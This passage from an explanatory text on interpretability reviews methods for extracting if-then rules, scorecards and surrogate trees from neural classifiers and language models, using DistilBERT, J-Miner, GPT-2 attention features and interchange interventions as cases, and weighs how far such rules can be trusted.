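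Geng and colleagues also applied the method to DistilBERT, a six-layer language model that another developer had trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. The model classified 80.59% of the test tweets correctly.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of its rules | 38.9% | 43.7% | 62.8% | 66.9% | 78.9% | 80.58% |

The rules from the last layer are almost exactly as accurate as the model, but that doesn't establish their fidelity, which is how often they make the same prediction as the model. Two classifiers that are each wrong about 19.4% of tweets could disagree on about 39% of them if they were wrong about different tweets. The real disagreement is probably much smaller, since the rules use the model's own units.

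Rules from the last layer also do so well for a less impressive reason. By that layer the model has nearly finished processing the tweet, and some units may already represent "this tweet is sad". A rule based on such a unit would be accurate but would not explain how the model recognised sadness.

To find out what the units respond to, Geng and colleagues hid words in the tweets and checked whether a rule stopped applying. In the last layer, the main rule for sadness depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression", while in the first layer it depended mostly on words such as "the", "of" and "when". Using the words alone to detect sadness gave an F-score of 0.50, compared with 0.30 for a standard dictionary of emotional words. The accurate rules therefore describe units that nobody can interpret directly, and translating them into words loses a lot of information.

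### Why text is difficult

Every loan application has the same dozen entries, so a tree can test any of them. Texts differ in length, and a given word can appear anywhere or not at all. We could give each word in the language its own yes-or-no column, but a rule about one word would usually cover very few texts, like the rules about single Facebook pages.

Such columns also ignore word order. "The film was good, not bad" and "the film was bad, not good" contain the same words, so no rule about which words are present can separate them. Adding columns for ordered pairs of words would help, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion such pairs. It is also harder to generate new inputs for text. An analyst can invent a loan applicant by drawing an income and a debt at random, but drawing words at random mostly produces nonsense, and the analyst can learn little from a model's response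 to nonsense about how it handles real messages.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, use the model's internal states instead of word columns. Their program converts the numbers in the model's middle and later layers into scores for words in its vocabulary and records the highest-scoring words. Each becomes a yes-or-no variable. The program keeps the variables that differ most between the classifier's two outputs, then combines them in either an if-then rule with at most five conditions or a scorecard that adds up weights.

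| Task | If-then rule, fidelity | Scorecard, fidelity | Scorecard using words in the text, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Formal or informal style | 94.0% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Toxic comments | 89.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Film reviews | 83.3% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Sentiment | 81.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Sarcasm | 69.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |

The scorecards use 16 variables and average 88.8%. Scorecards with only one variable still average 76.7%, while always guessing the classifier's more common output gives between 50% and 57%.

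These results give some evidence about the accuracy of if-then rules, which Eshbaugh's linear formulas could not provide. On toxic comments, the rule disagreed with the classifier about 10.5% of the time but was only 1.2 percentage points less accurate. On film reviews, it disagreed 16.7% of the time and was 12 points less accurate.

A scorecard that copies a classifier should also copy its mistakes. On 281 test examples that the classifiers got wrong, the scorecards reproduced 66% of the mistakes, compared with 51% for scorecards that used words. But when Gao and colleagues kept the same variables and refitted the weights to the correct labels, the new scorecards still reproduced 64%. Most of the shared mistakes therefore come from the variables, or from texts that would mislead any classifier, so we can learn little from them about how the model combines its evidence.

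The variables' names can also mislead. The word that names a variable was in the text only about 10% of the time. In the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the program detected "amazing" at the word "soooo". The variable is a pattern of numbers that often goes with the word "amazing", but someone who read the rule "if amazing, then positive" would probably think of the word itself.

Gao and colleagues then trained a small separate model to predict the 16 variables from the text, so that the scorecard could run without the original classifier. When they also trained it to match the classifier's outputs, fidelity rose from 91.1% to 93.3%, but it matched the classifier's internal states less closely, with its F-score on the variables falling from 0.69 to 0.66. It got all 16 right for only 17% of texts.

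### Rules for single features of a language model

J-Miner's rules start from internal states and don't describe what produced them. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) study that earlier step in the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an old and fairly small language model. Attention heads are the parts that combine information from different positions in a text. A second program, a sparse autoencoder, breaks each head's output into features, each of which is active for only some texts. The researchers then look for rules that predict when a feature is active.

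The simplest kind of rule names two words in order. For example, one feature is active when "if" appears and "then" follows later. Friedman and colleagues report that about 100 such rules per feature, joined by "or", describe most features well. That is a long description of one feature, and they trained 2,048 features for each head. The 24,576 possible input features also form about 600 million pairs, so the program keeps only the 10,000 that look most promising.

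Some rules depend on the absence of a word. One feature responds to the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", unless "twitter" also appears. The word "twitter" draws attention away from "://", which weakens the feature. Someone who looked only at texts that activate this feature could easily miss the exception. The researchers found signs of such exceptions for more than a quarter of features, even in the first layer. To check them, they inserted the interfering word into texts that activated a feature, and the feature became weaker with each extra copy. A few other features seem to count occurrences of a word, such as one that grows stronger as "games" appears more often.

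The test makes the rules look somewhat better than they are. It compared the texts that activated each feature most strongly with random texts that did not activate that feature at all. Random texts rarely resemble the strong examples, so this comparison would seldom expose a rule that is too broad. The rules also worked less well in later layers, where the features are less closely tied to the words in the text.

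### Changing what a rule names

If a rule includes an internal quantity, we can test the rule by changing that quantity and checking whether the output changes as the rule predicts.

Changing the text is a weak version of this test. Gao and colleagues found the variable that contributed most to each decision, deleted the words where the program had detected it, and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction. On average, it did so 12 percentage points more often than when they deleted the same number of random words. They point out that deleting words can change several variables at once, so the test does not isolate the effect of one variable.

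A stronger test changes the internal value directly and leaves the input alone. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs a network on two applicants, then repeats the first run with a hidden unit's value copied from the second. If that unit determines the decision, the first applicant should now get the second applicant's result.

In this test, copying one hidden unit is enough to transfer the decision in network A, but two must be copied in network B. There are 16 ways to choose a first and a second applicant from the four types, and in 10 of them the two applicants already have the same decision. Copying A's hidden unit gives the second applicant's decision in all 16 pairs. Copying B's debts unit does so in 12, and copying both of B's units does so in all 16.

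He and colleagues ran this test on 30 trained networks, all 100% accurate, that track whether they have seen an odd or even number of ones. To transfer the answer more than 90% of the time, the researchers had to copy two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They found similar differences between language models of the same design that had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The original GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while five retrained versions needed two each.

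The count depends partly on the threshold. If we required success in only 70% of pairs, one unit would be enough for network B. When He and colleagues raised the threshold to 95%, some of the retrained models needed two heads and others three.

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) connects this kind of test to if-then rules. For arithmetic, one of the paper's tasks, the program first looks for conditions that separate the problems a model gets right from those it gets wrong, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". It then replaces individual internal values with a fixed baseline, such as their average, and records which answers change. For each value that matters, it learns a rule that predicts which problems the replacement will affect. To save time, the program replaces values in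 groups and looks more closely only at groups that could contain an influential one.

It is important to compare against problems that don't meet the rule's conditions, because removing almost any essential part of a model can ruin an answer. Suppose a model correctly solves 100 problems that meet the conditions and 100 that do not. If replacing one value inside the model spoils 60 answers in the first group and 5 in the second, the rule describes when that value matters. If it spoils 60 and 58, the value matters for arithmetic in general, and the rule does not describe its role.

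### When several explanations pass

Even these tests may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical problems so that they could check every part of each network against many possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, solved the "one or the other, but not both" problem perfectly. The researchers tested two different step-by-step procedures for solving it. Both passed the interchange test perfectly, each in several different places in the network.

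This is a problem for anyone claiming that a network follows one particular procedure, but it matters less for narrower claims. He et al. tested statements such as "some set of at most three heads carries the answer", which can be true even if several different sets qualify. They confirmed 220 of 223 such claims about seven language models. Fewer explanations may also pass when networks are larger and tests are more demanding, since the networks that Méloux et al. could search completely were very small.

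Méloux and colleagues discuss whether we need a single explanation. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict or change what a network does. Two explanations could both meet that standard, although someone who wants to understand the network might find having both unsatisfying.

### Using surrogates as summaries

On the pragmatic view, a surrogate tree is useful even if it provides no reliable information about the network's hidden units. The network may have millions of weights, but a reader can quickly see from a tree with a few leaves which kinds of applicant the network mostly refuses.

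Users can also get answers from a tree that would otherwise take many runs of the network. A program by State and colleagues lets the user leave some facts blank. In one example, a tree predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the room temperature and the warmth a heater adds. Given only a room temperature of −10°C, the program finds that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. A bank could use the same method to find the conditions under which the network would approve a low-income applicant. The program always describes the tree correctly, but its answers are true of the network only where the two agree.

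A surrogate's rules are also a good source of testable predictions. The rule "If debts and low income, then refuse" implies that the network will refuse new applicants with both problems, and the tree's other rules imply that it will approve them if they clear their debts. The bank can check both predictions by running the network, and the second would fail for the self-employed applicant.

The rule also doesn't show whether the network has a hidden unit for "debts and low income". Network A has one and network B doesn't, and finding this out requires a test inside the network. A bank can forecast refusals without that test, but an engineer who wants to stop them by editing the network needs it, because B has no such unit to edit.
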